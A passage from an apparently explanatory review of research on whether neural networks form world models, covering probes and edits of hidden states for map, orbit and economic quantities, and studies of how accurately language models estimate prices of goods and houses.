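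Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, interpreting those routes as favourably as they could. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to routes from the true map at the same rate as the network made them. The map drawn from those routes looked far more like Manhattan.

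The study also includes a small test in which general language models had to work out who sits where from a few statements about three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often gave different answers about which statements could be added next to two sets that left the same seating arrangements open. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the exact score matters less than the finding that a model can solve these puzzles without consistently tracking which arrangements are still possible.

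Changing the training objective has helped only a little with the shortest-path data. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict up to eight turns ahead and to keep those predictions consistent with the network's later hidden states. The share of valid routes with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%.

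### Orbits without gravity

A second study from the same group, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns why planets move as they do. Johannes Kepler accurately described orbits as ellipses, but Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained them and solved problems that the ellipses did not cover. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation they account for) above 0.9999.

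To find out what it had learned, they gave it a new task with few examples and watched how it filled in the rest. Any learner has to go beyond its examples somehow, and a learner with a model of gravity should do so in a way that depends on the masses, positions and velocities. The researchers call this an inductive bias probe. In one version they trained the orbit network further to predict the force on each planet, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. The correct law is

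F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. A simple method that received the true masses and positions led to the correct law every time, so the task was feasible.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a patchwork of rules of thumb that each work for part of the data. They found something similar in Othello. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether two move sequences that led to the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had already been trained on 20 million games scored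 0.70, and one with no earlier training on games scored 0.71. Networks asked to reproduce the whole board often got discs wrong but still ended up with the right set of legal moves, which was enough for the original task.

This is consistent with the editing experiments, which show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to predict moves, because a network can use a representation for one task and not for another.

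Liu and colleagues argue that much of the failure with orbits came from how the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. At the start of training, the network treats neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, and even after training the best linear map of positions had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate distances, a network can hardly learn a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues therefore fed in coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise during training so that the network learned to correct small errors. Its predictions improved, but when it could see 100 past positions it still did not rely on forces, and its hidden states instead encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. The hidden states encoded the force, with an R² of 0.999, only when the researchers limited the network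 to the last two positions, which are all that Newton's law requires here.

Their test is easier than the original because all the planets orbit the same mass and the force depends only on distance. They also read the force with a probe but did not edit it. The network that fitted ellipses predicted distant positions more accurately than the one that computed forces, because noise affected it less. In this case the better predictor described the pattern rather than its cause, whereas Sutskever argues that better prediction eventually requires a model of whatever produced the data.

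### Which statistics a network keeps

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines which parts of its world's state a network keeps when it doesn't learn the whole state. The paper uses a world simple enough to solve exactly. A walker takes 20 steps on a grid, each up, down, left or right, and must finish at a given point. All paths that do so are equally likely. A small transformer takes the first few moves, up to eight, as input and predicts the next.

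The best prediction of the next move depends only on where the walker is and how many steps remain, not on the order of its past moves. For example, a walker four squares to the right of its target with 12 steps left moves left with probability 44%, right with 11%, and up or down with 22% each.

The task had three versions: one with the target at the starting point, one with two possible targets, and one with obstacles. In all three, the network's first stage computed nearly the same thing, the average of the moves so far. After right, right, up, right, left, the walker is two squares to the right and one up, so the average is (0.4, 0.2). This average and a signal for the number of steps taken together determine the position. The later stage, which differed between versions, turned the position into probabilities for the next move.

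The obstacles were there to distinguish between two explanations. Because of them, the walker could only go up or down from three of the positions, so these positions had the same possible next moves but led to different futures. A network that kept only what it needed to predict the next move could have represented the three positions identically, but the transformers represented them differently.

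This network learned more of the world than its immediate task required, while Vafa's Othello networks seemed to keep only enough for the next move. The Leipzig researchers attribute this to the design of transformers, which can easily average over past moves, and the average happens to give a position. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads one token at a time, predicted equally well but mixed the position with other information. The amount of reusable structure thus depends on the network's design as well as the data. Averaging works for moves on a grid because their order doesn't matter, but order does matter in bargaining, where an offer of $60 followed by one of $50 is not the same as $50 followed by $60.

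### Predicting what a store will show

Each of these networks learned a single small world from scratch. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general language models predict the results of actions. The model acts as the environment. It reads what has happened so far and an agent's latest action, such as "open drawer 2", then writes what the agent would see next. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the real response exactly.

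The environments included household tasks, school science experiments, a text adventure and WebShop, a simulated online store. Three worked examples in the prompt helped a lot in the structured settings, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65% to 77% on household tasks and from 57% to 73% on science. In the store, examples helped most models by only a few points, and Claude's score fell slightly. The paper's text says accuracy there levelled off in the mid-50s, but its results table gives 57% to 66%. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on records of these environments, worked much better. Two small open models with 7 and 8 billion weights reached more than 99% on household tasks after training on 40,000 recorded attempts, and 77% to 79% in the store after training on 70,000.

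Part of the difference comes from what the model was told. In the household tasks it received a full description of the starting state, including what was inside the closed drawers, so it had to apply rules to known facts. Nobody could supply such a description of the store. When an agent searches for "blue kettle under $40", the model has to predict a page of specific products and prices. These depend on the store's stock and search engine, so even a model that understands shopping well has no way of knowing them.

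Another experiment supports that explanation. Li and colleagues had agents complete whole tasks in the simulated store, then replayed their actions in the real WebShop. With GPT-4o as the agent, the replayed actions succeeded only 56% as often as the agent did when it worked in WebShop directly. When the simulation began with real search results, the figure rose to almost 100%. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned what clicks and filters do, and mainly lacked facts about what was for sale.

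The researchers also used the simulation to check purchases before the agent made them, because checkout in WebShop is final. If the world model predicted that a purchase would fail, the agent kept shopping. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 34%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. More checks did not reliably help, and with 50, Claude's rate was back at 62%.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models in text, reports that in text games, strong prompted models had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that the environment made by itself. Such changes matter outside a store. In the bicycle errand, for example, another buyer may take the bicycle while the parent is still thinking.

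### A second look inside the taxi network

The newest of these tests, from September 2026, is also about taxis. Vafa and colleagues had inferred a bad map from bad routes, but *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports a good map in the hidden states of the network trained on random walks. For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the hidden states of rides passing through it to get a direction, u, that represented that place. Using these directions, they could tell where a taxi was with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections.

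They also showed that the network uses the map. In their "teleportation" test, a taxi stands at intersection X, one move from its goal, and the researchers edit the hidden state h to put it at T, on a different side of the same goal:

h_new = h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

A network that relies on its position should now choose the turn that leads from T to the goal. The network did so in 93% of 200 sampled cases, compared with 8% when the researchers inserted random intersections.

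The network fails because it loses track of its position on the map. It represents some 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a wrong intersection can override it, and the network makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. This happens especially late in long rides that are still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with forced detours rose from 63% to 72%. Losing track of its position therefore explains a good part, but not all, of the network's trouble with detours.

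The networks trained on shortest paths do seem to have poor maps. The same method located the taxi reliably at only 13 to 17% of intersections, and these networks almost never reached their goal in the detour test. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the training data matter most. This is not encouraging for a buyer, because writing about purchases probably resembles shortest paths more than random walks. People describe sensible offers and deals that worked, and seldom record what happens after someone offers $5 for a $70 bicycle.

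These percentages don't apply to a frontier model, which is vastly larger, has learned from far more varied text and can consult a real map. But Othello-GPT and the random-walk network still show that predicting tokens can produce a representation of the world that a network uses, and the shortest-path network shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good one. These methods can't easily show which of these networks a frontier model resembles when it deals with used bicycles. Beckmann and colleagues needed the network's weights, the taxi's true position at every step and many rides through each intersection. Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models, and even the companies that have them lack a record of the true state of every bicycle for sale.

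*From Word to World* tested models that were at the frontier in late 2025, but only by prompting them. Their successors may well do better, though they will still need real search results to identify what is for sale.

The taxi network is also a reason for caution in diagnosing mistakes. An agent that makes a foolish offer three days into an errand may misunderstand how sellers behave, or it may understand them but have lost track of which seller it is writing to. A written record of offers and replies could help with the second problem, but probably not the first.

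## Economic quantities inside the network

Governments publish rents, incomes and unemployment rates for every American county, and listed companies publish their accounts. Researchers can use these figures to check whether a network's hidden states contain the true quantity, much as they used the Othello board. The main test used general language models trained on ordinary text, so it is closer to a buyer's question than the taxi-route test was.

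### Incomes, rents and late mortgages

In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill of the Bank of England gave language models unfinished sentences that named a variable, a region and a year, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They recorded the number each model wrote next and its hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.

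The two largest datasets covered 3,142 US counties and 1,986 listed US firms, with nine statistics for each county or firm. Smaller ones covered regions of the UK, Germany and the EU. The main model was Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The researchers fitted a linear probe to its hidden states at layer 25 of 32, each a list of 4,096 numbers. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights to keep the probe from memorising its examples.

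They divided the counties into five groups, fitted the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating which group was held out. They kept all of a state's counties in the same group. Otherwise the probe could have learned Ohio's typical rate from some of its counties and applied it to the others.

The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the counties in exactly the right order and 0 if their order is unrelated to the true one.

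| Statistic | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Average house price, UK districts | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Two-bedroom rent, US counties | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Income per person, US counties | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days late, US counties | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.68 | 0.03 |
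| Total assets, US firms | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Price-to-book ratio, US firms | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The written answers were about as good as the probe on statistics that people often write about, such as population, and much worse on most of those that people rarely write about. Across the county and firm statistics, the probe beat the written answers by an average of about 16 points (0.16) for Llama 3 8B and for the 70-billion-weight version, and by more for two smaller models.

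Rank correlation ignores scale, so a model that doubled every rent would still get a perfect score. A high score means that the hidden states can be used to tell which county has higher rents, but it doesn't show that they can give usable rent estimates without true examples to set the scale.

Letting a model reason before answering did not make it as accurate as the probe on most statistics. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the model it was built from. It did substantially better on the three county statistics where the original model was worst, but it did not improve consistently, and the probe was more accurate than both models on most statistics.

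### Why written answers cluster

Many of the written answers for county population were exactly right, especially for large counties. For the other county statistics that Buckmann and colleagues plotted, the written answers clustered at a few values, while the probe's estimates were more spread out but not exact.

A likely reason is that a written answer gives only one number. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to three possible rates of late mortgages, 1%, 2% and 4%. The probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for one county, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for another. The most likely rate is 2% in both counties, so the model may well write "2%" for each. But the averages are 2.1% and 2.7%, and a probe can detect that difference. Buckmann and colleagues suggest that post-training may also contribute, since training a model not to make things up could make it less likely to give educated guesses.

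The written answer and the probe are two ways of reading the same network. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) sets out the algebra for a model that reads a patient's notes and answers with one of two words:

log(P_negative / P_positive) ≈ u · h

Here h is the hidden state from which the model computes its answer, and u is the difference between the model's fixed output weights for the two words. A probe replaces u with a direction fitted to what happened to the patients, so it should predict those outcomes better.

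The county comparison is uneven in the same way, because the probe was trained on true figures for other counties. Just 50 examples were enough for it to beat the written answers on nearly every statistic. In a fairer version, the researchers trained a small network on the true values of the other statistics, but used only the language model's written answers for the statistic they wanted to estimate. The network's estimates still beat those answers by 7.2 points on average. This is better evidence that the language model already held the information, because the network was given no true values for the target statistic.

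Similar gaps appear outside economics. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) take pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, and measure the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They scored answers to about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book, once with a probe and once with the model's output probabilities. Measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the probe (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

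The gap between what models encode and what they write also appears when they compare numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. In seven open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, probes found the right answer at least 93% of the time, while the models wrote it 50% to 70% of the time. Two of the models almost always named whichever number came second. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised the average written accuracy from 57% to 92%, so training can remove most of the gap, at least on a narrow task. GPT-4.1 scored 94% with a single example in the prompt.

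The advantage of hidden states also shrinks against a stronger baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first built error detectors from the information in a model's output, then added hidden states. It scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the score by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On the other task, the gain was less than 0.01, though the baseline was already close to perfect.

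### The inflation of birds

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers read far too much into successful probes. They were responding to the map of the world that Gurnee and Tegmark had found in Llama 2. To show how easily such a map can appear, they took noisy coordinates for 4,217 places, added 490 columns of random numbers, and passed everything through a small, untrained network. A linear probe on the result still recovered a rough map, because enough of the information in the coordinates survived the pass through the network.

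Altmeyer and colleagues fitted probes to the hidden states of FOMC-RoBERTa to estimate consumer price inflation. This language model is much smaller than Llama 2, and other researchers had trained it to classify sentences from the US Federal Reserve as "hawkish" (favouring high interest rates to control inflation), "dovish" or neutral. The probes worked to some extent, but overall were not significantly better than simple forecasts from past values.

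The researchers then tried the inflation probe on 40 made-up sentences, ten each about rising prices, falling prices, growing numbers of hawks and shrinking numbers of doves, and compared its estimates with those for random noise. Estimates were higher for rising prices and lower for falling prices. But sentences like "The number of hawks is at all-time highs" also raised the estimate, and sentences about shrinking numbers of doves lowered it, though somewhat less. The probe was therefore not responding only to prices. It may have been detecting the language of levels that are rising or above target, which is common when central bankers talk about inflation.

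The control has weaknesses of its own. The researchers wrote half of the sentences. For the rest, they had ChatGPT generate candidates, sorted these by the probe's output, and picked five per category by hand, which could easily have favoured sentences that produced the effect. Birds were also a poor choice of subject, because FOMC-RoBERTa was trained to tell hawkish sentences from dovish ones, so the word "hawks" alone might raise the estimate. A linear probe also gives a number for any text, and nothing in the Federal Reserve's sentences could have trained this one to ignore birds. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can succeed without isolating the quantity it is named after, but it doesn't show whether the network itself confuses prices with birds.

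### Whether the objection applies to the counties

The county results are harder to explain away. For a given statistic, every prompt has the same wording apart from the place name, so the probe can't rank counties by the tone of the sentence. The answers also weren't fed in, as Altmeyer and colleagues did with their coordinates. The prompt does give some hints, since it names the state and a county called San something is probably in the Southwest. But on the seven statistics tested other than population, the probe also beat the written answers within most states that have at least 50 counties, so it wasn't just sorting counties by state. Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of Llama would show how much the names alone reveal.

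A subtler form of the objection does apply. The network may encode only that a county is poor, rural and southern, and the probe may have learned to estimate the rate of late mortgages by adding these up. The evidence is mixed. On the regional datasets, the probe did worse when the prompt contained only the name of a place than when it also named the statistic. The statistic's name is the same for every county, so it can't help with the ranking by itself, and the network must be combining it with what it has learned about each place. For firms, however, the firm's name alone worked equally well on most statistics, which suggests that the probe was reading a general profile of the firm.

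Probes trained on some statistics also tended to do poorly on others. When Buckmann and colleagues trained a probe on all but one of the statistics in a dataset and tested it on the one left out, its estimates were usually less accurate than the model's written answers. Probes trained on unemployment in the UK and Europe did not predict US unemployment well either. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues similarly found that the directions for correctness on different kinds of question were nearly at right angles in two of the three models compared. So these hidden states don't seem to contain a single scale of quantity that a probe can read for any statistic.

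A researcher could adapt the bird test by fitting a probe for late mortgages, then applying it to prompts that ask about rainfall in the same counties. If the probe still ranked the counties by late mortgages nearly as well, it would be picking up a general profile of each county.

A profile can support a decent estimate, and human experts often estimate the same way. But an estimate built from poverty and region can miss the effect of unusual events. If one county let every homeowner postpone repayments for a year, that estimate would not change, while someone who understood what a late mortgage is would revise it. Neither experiment tested for this understanding.

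### Changing a number inside the network

Editing a network's internal state can show whether the network uses what a probe finds, and can also test whether the state represents a quantity. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), if moving the state towards the true value corrects a wrong answer, the state had been misrepresenting the quantity, which only a representation can do.

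With a county or a bicycle, a researcher could shift the hidden state h along the probe's direction w until the probe reads a chosen target:

h_new = h + [(target − current reading) / ‖w‖²] w

If the probe reads $100 for a bicycle and the researcher edits the model's activations until the probe reads $120, the model should write a higher price but give the same answer about the bicycle's wheel size. The same kind of edit worked in the Othello model, where it changed the representation of a board square instead of a quantity.

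In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) changed a model's answers about numeric facts, such as birth years and populations, by pushing its hidden state along a direction for each property. Llama 2 13B correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. As they pushed the state further along the "birth year" direction, the answer moved to 1929, 1957 and 1968. Over 100 people, the rank correlation between the size of the push and the stated year averaged 0.84. For the populations of places it was only 0.65, and the answers moved in jumps. The stated population of Zittau, a German town, went from 40,000 to 10 million after one small step, then to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. People have often written the last two figures as the populations of China and the world. This supports the idea that written answers tend towards common numbers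 even when the underlying state changes gradually.

Editing along one property's direction also changed answers about other properties, with an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the intended property. Some of this is reasonable, since a person born later usually dies later. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, the correlation was 0.53 for other properties and 0.65 for the intended one, so many of its directions may encode little more than "large" or "small". This is the same as the bird problem, but it affects the model's answers as well as a probe.

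Other experiments edited models' internal representations during calculations and comparisons. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that increasing the encoded result of a sum raised the written result in up to 73% of cases. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), similar edits reversed models' answers about which of two things had the larger value, mainly when the edits were made in the first half of the layers. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which tested amounts with units, editing the difference between the numbers or between the units steered the answers more than editing the overall size of each amount. A model that compares $2 a day with $50 a month this way may be comparing 2 with 50 and day with month separately, instead of converting both costs to the same period.

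In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025, revised November 2026), Chen, Didisheim and colleagues come closest to studying an economic judgement. They split the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into 131,072 features and picked out 7,278 related to economics. As they raised one feature associated with risk aversion, the model gradually shifted from choosing a stock fund to choosing government bonds. The same edit didn't change its choice between two equally risky projects worth $12 million and $7 million, but telling the model in words to be more risk-averse eventually made it pick the $7 million project.

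The researchers also edited a forecast. Given news of a housing crisis, the model predicted that the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills would rise because investors would rush to buy them, although such buying pushes the rate down. After the researchers strengthened a feature for quantitative easing (large-scale bond buying by a central bank), the model predicted a fall and cited the central bank's response. They already knew that rates had fallen in the 2008 crisis, so this shows control over the answer rather than forecasting skill. The edits changed which considerations the model applied, not a stored price.

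Asking the model what it relied on cannot replace such edits. Chen and colleagues had it rate the importance of 46 topics for each of 14 forecasts. Its ratings only partly matched the topics' measured influence, and for four forecasts the correlation was not statistically significant.

No published study seems to have edited a price in a model's hidden states and checked whether the price it quotes changes to match, or repeated the county test on a current model. Llama 3 8B dates from 2024. Most of the other models whose hidden states these researchers read or edited are no larger, and several are older. Today's leading models probably give more accurate figures for rare statistics, just as GPT-4.1 was better at comparing numbers. But better answers wouldn't show whether the gap between hidden states and written answers has closed, and for closed models only the developers can check.

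## How well models estimate prices

Researchers have compared the prices that language models write with real prices for phones, dresses, cars, boats and houses. The reported errors range from a few percent to several hundred percent, partly because some goods are harder to price and partly because the studies measure error differently.

### Measuring the error

Suppose four used bicycles sell for $40, $60, $100 and $300, and a model estimates $100, $66, $90 and $240. The estimates are off by 150%, 10%, 10% and 20% of the real prices. The usual measures summarise this as follows:

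- Mean percentage error: (150 + 10 + 10 + 20) / 4 = 47.5%.
- Median percentage error: 15%, halfway between the two middle values.
- Share within 20% of the real price: three out of four, or 75%.
- Weighted percentage error, which divides the total error in dollars by the total of the real prices: 136 / 500 = 27%.
- Mean log error, the average size of ln(estimate / price): 0.335. Since e^0.335 is about 1.4, the estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.4.

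One cheap bicycle accounts for most of the first figure. Percentage error is capped at 100% for underestimates but has no limit for overestimates, so a few cheap items with large overestimates can dominate the mean. Under the log error, an estimate of twice the price is as bad as an estimate of half the price.

Several of these studies use the seller's asking price as the "real" price, although nobody knows whether a buyer paid it.

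### Second-hand goods

Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for used goods, suggests prices to people listing items. *LLP* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes the pricing system and reports a test on 72,561 items in 55 categories, from graphics cards to concert tickets. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and counted an estimate as acceptable if it fell within 20% of the seller's listing price. "Standardised" goods are those with a definite brand and model number, such as phones.

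| Method | Standardised goods | Other goods | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| Model fine-tuned on past listings | 17% | 24% | 22% |
| Average price of 50 similar listings | 32% | 17% | 23% |
| Xianyu's previous system | 43% | 31% | 37% |
| Model given 50 similar listings | 61% | 42% | 49% |
| Full system (listings and further training) | 65% | 48% | 55% |

Judging by the log error, the model's price estimates were typically off by a factor of 3 without similar listings in its prompt and by a factor of 1.5 with them.

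Supplying a model with looked-up information in this way is called retrieval. For each item, the system searches listings from the previous 90 days, leaves out suspected counterfeits and other anomalies, keeps listings that attracted many clicks, and gives the model the 50 most similar ones with their prices. The first listing helps most, raising the share of the full system's estimates that fall within 20% of the item's price from 19% to 46%. With 50 listings, the share is 55%.

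Fine-tuning helped much less than retrieval because the model has to store what it learns about market prices in its weights. From some 580,000 past listings, it could learn roughly how descriptions relate to prices, but the right price for a particular handbag depends on what similar handbags cost this month. With retrieval, the model starts from those prices and only has to judge how this handbag differs. The fine-tuned model also did poorly on 611 categories it had not seen in training, where 6% of its estimates were within 20% of the actual price, compared with 35% for the untuned model with retrieved listings.

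However, simply averaging 50 listed prices gave much worse estimates than having the model read the same listings. A median would probably have done better than the average, since one absurd price distorts it less, but it still would not have accounted for differences in condition, such as a cracked screen. For an iPhone 16, the full system suggested $840 with 95% battery health, $780 with 70%, and $653 with a dead battery, while the previous system suggested $870 each time. The model evidently encodes some information about how condition affects price, and uses it when it has a current price to adjust.

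Larger models gained little more from the same listings. Without special training, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got about 53% of their estimates within 20%, compared with 49% for the small Qwen model. Wang and colleagues sorted the full system's failures by hand and attributed about 40% to differences in what sellers wanted, such as a quick sale. If one seller asks $60 for a bicycle and another asks $100 for an identical one, no single estimate can be within 20% of both. Descriptions that left out important details caused another 20% of failures, and poor matches among the listings caused 20% more. Only the remaining 20% came from the model's faulty reasoning.

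In a ten-day live trial, 72% of the system's suggestions were within 20% of the price the seller set, compared with 40% for the old system. The 72% figure somewhat overstates the system's accuracy, because sellers saw the suggestion before setting a price and 17% of them accepted it unchanged.

### Products, vehicles and houses

Fine-tuning did far better in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues, 2025), which trained Mistral-7B, another small open model, on old listings of Amazon products, used cars and boats. The table compares the fine-tuned model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received up to 2,048 examples in its prompt, and with a method that uses the prices of the most similar items. The rows on houses come from *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025), which gave GPT-4o-mini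 ten comparable properties for each house, half of them nearby and half similar in features such as size. The trained model in those rows is LightGBM, a standard statistical method built from decision trees. All figures are mean percentage errors.

| Goods | Prompted language model | Similar items | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 38.5% | 42.7% | 16.9% |
| Used cars | 275% | 58.2% | 6.3% |
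| Used boats | 30.0% | 71.0% | 21.2% |
| Houses, King County (US) | 18.6% | 21.1% | 13.8% |
| Houses, Flanders | 31.7% | 32.1% | 26.3% |
| Houses, Barcelona | 18.4% | 26.4% | 15.6% |
| Houses, Beijing | 41.3% | 38.1% | 10.6% |

The average error of 275% for cars exaggerates how inaccurate the estimates were. An average that high can only come from very large overestimates of some cheap cars, and the weighted error was 53%. Some of the listings were also five to ten years old, and the published prompt did not ask for the price in a particular year, so Claude may have given more recent prices.

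The 6.3% figure may make the trained model look more accurate than it is. Its error on cars was 27% with 1,000 training examples and still 19% with 100,000, then fell by two thirds with the full 350,000. This late drop could mean that some test cars had nearly identical dealer listings in the training set. Even the more modest results show that a small language model can learn prices well when it has many examples from the same market and period. Wang and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model a harder test, because all of its training listings were older than the test items.

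The usual training penalty ignores how far off a wrong number is, so Vedula and colleagues also replaced the part of the network that predicts tokens with one that outputs numbers. This let them penalise the model according to the size of its error. In a preliminary test, the change lowered the error by only 1.1 percentage points, so the usual penalty seems to have made the estimates only slightly worse here.

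Recognising a bad price appears to be easier for models than estimating a good one. Before the experiments, Vedula and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet remove listings with implausible prices, such as a 2015 Mercedes for $1. People who checked a sample without seeing Claude's decisions agreed with it on 95% of the products and 94% of the cars. A buyer might therefore get more reliable help by asking a model whether $90 is a reasonable price than by asking it to estimate one, but the evidence so far covers only prices that are badly wrong.

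GPT-4o-mini estimated house prices more accurately than the average price of similar properties did in three of the four markets, and it came fairly close to the accuracy of a LightGBM model trained on thousands of local prices. Its error in King County fell to 13.9%, level with LightGBM's, when the prompt included a market report and ten nearby houses, but this was the best of twelve prompts.

Newer models can still estimate house prices poorly without local prices. *GenZ* (Jojic and Jojic, 2025) reports a December 2025 test in which GPT-5 had a median error of 38% when it relied on its general knowledge of houses. In the paper's own method, a language model answers yes-or-no questions about each listing, for instance about architectural details, and a statistical model learns from local prices how much each answer is worth. When the statistical model misprices a group of houses, the language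 model compares them with others and proposes a new question. This method had a median error of 12%. Much of GPT-5's error therefore seems to come from not knowing what features are worth in a particular market, while language models can recognise the features well enough to be useful.

Doing well on one kind of price does not mean a model will do well on another. *MacroLens* (2026) tested five language models on valuing properties without any examples. All five beat conventional methods on rents, but their errors on sale prices ranged from 155% to 199% (Gemini 3 Flash), compared with 77% for the best conventional method. The sale-price test was very hard, since even an error of 77% is too large to be useful to a buyer.

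### How sure the model is

A rough estimate can still be useful to a buyer who knows how rough it is. Geerts and colleagues asked language models for a range that should contain the true price 90% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it for 36% of houses in King County, 26% in Flanders, 40% in Barcelona and 1% in Beijing. Llama 3.1 70B did better, with 51% to 64% outside Beijing. Both models were poorly calibrated, in that they were far more confident than their accuracy justified. LightGBM's ranges, which a statistical procedure had widened to reflect its past errors, contained the price 85% to 91% of the time. They were also much wider, averaging about $316,000 in King County, against $98,000 for GPT-4o-mini.

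Training can produce honest ranges. The model that Vedula and colleagues trained outputs 200 quantiles, each a price that a given share of such items should fall below. For a quantile q at level τ and a true price y, the penalty is

τ(y − q) + max(q − y, 0)

At the 90% level, the penalty is 9 points when q is $10 below the actual price and 1 point when it is $10 above, so the average penalty is smallest when 90% of prices lie below q. After training, the share of items priced below a predicted quantile differed from the quantile's stated level by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points. The width of the predicted ranges also varied sensibly between types of goods. For cars, the range meant to hold 95% of prices was about a fifth as wide as the price. For boats, it was wider than the price itself, perhaps because only 8,000 boats were available for training.

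This works only for someone who can retrain the model. Most buyers would ask a model how confident it is, but Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) found in *From Critic to Confidence* that neither the confidence models stated nor the probabilities of their tokens identified bad estimates well. They tested two small Qwen models on the prices of household appliances. The larger was off by $18.62 on average, and by $11.59 after fine-tuning. To test each measure of confidence, they discarded estimates in order, least confident first, and looked at how quickly the average error of the rest fell.

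What worked better was a second network, called a critic, which some kinds of reward training already use to predict the reward an answer will get. Dhaliwal and colleagues made the reward depend on the error in dollars:

reward ∝ exp(−error² / (2 × 10²))

An error of $7.50 earns 75% of the full reward, and an error of $30 earns about 1%. A critic that predicts this reward is in effect predicting the size of the pricing error. Its predictions ranked the estimates more reliably than the other signals did, even on electronics, which it had not trained on. This approach was slightly less accurate than plain fine-tuning, which gave the smallest errors on appliances.

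Token probabilities were more useful on Xianyu, where the system withholds a suggestion if the model's probabilities for the digits of the price are too spread out. For phones, this left 70% of items with a suggestion, and 78% of those suggestions were within 20%. The probabilities may be more informative there because the model is given comparable listings. If the prices of those listings vary widely, or there are no such listings, the right price is less certain.

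The models in these confidence tests are small or date from 2024. Current frontier models may give better price ranges, but a buyer should test them on goods with known prices before relying on them.

### One necklace in four settings

*Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, by the independent researcher Brianne Lee (2026), tests the most recent models for a different kind of error. Lee bought a chunky gold-tone necklace online for $2.43 and photographed it in four ways: worn with a tailored blazer in a wood-panelled room, worn at a party, worn with a flannel shirt and a backwards cap in a recycling yard, and lying flat with no person in the picture. In July 2026, models estimated its price from one photograph at a time, in about ten separate sessions for each. The table gives geometric means, which are less distorted by a few very high estimates than ordinary averages are.

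| Model | Formal | Party | Recycling yard | Lying flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $62 | $29 | $19 | $19 |
| GPT-5.6 | $61 | $129 | $46 | $31 |
| Grok 4.5 | $62 | $45 | $50 | $33 |
| Kimi K3 | $104 | $50 | $29 | $46 |

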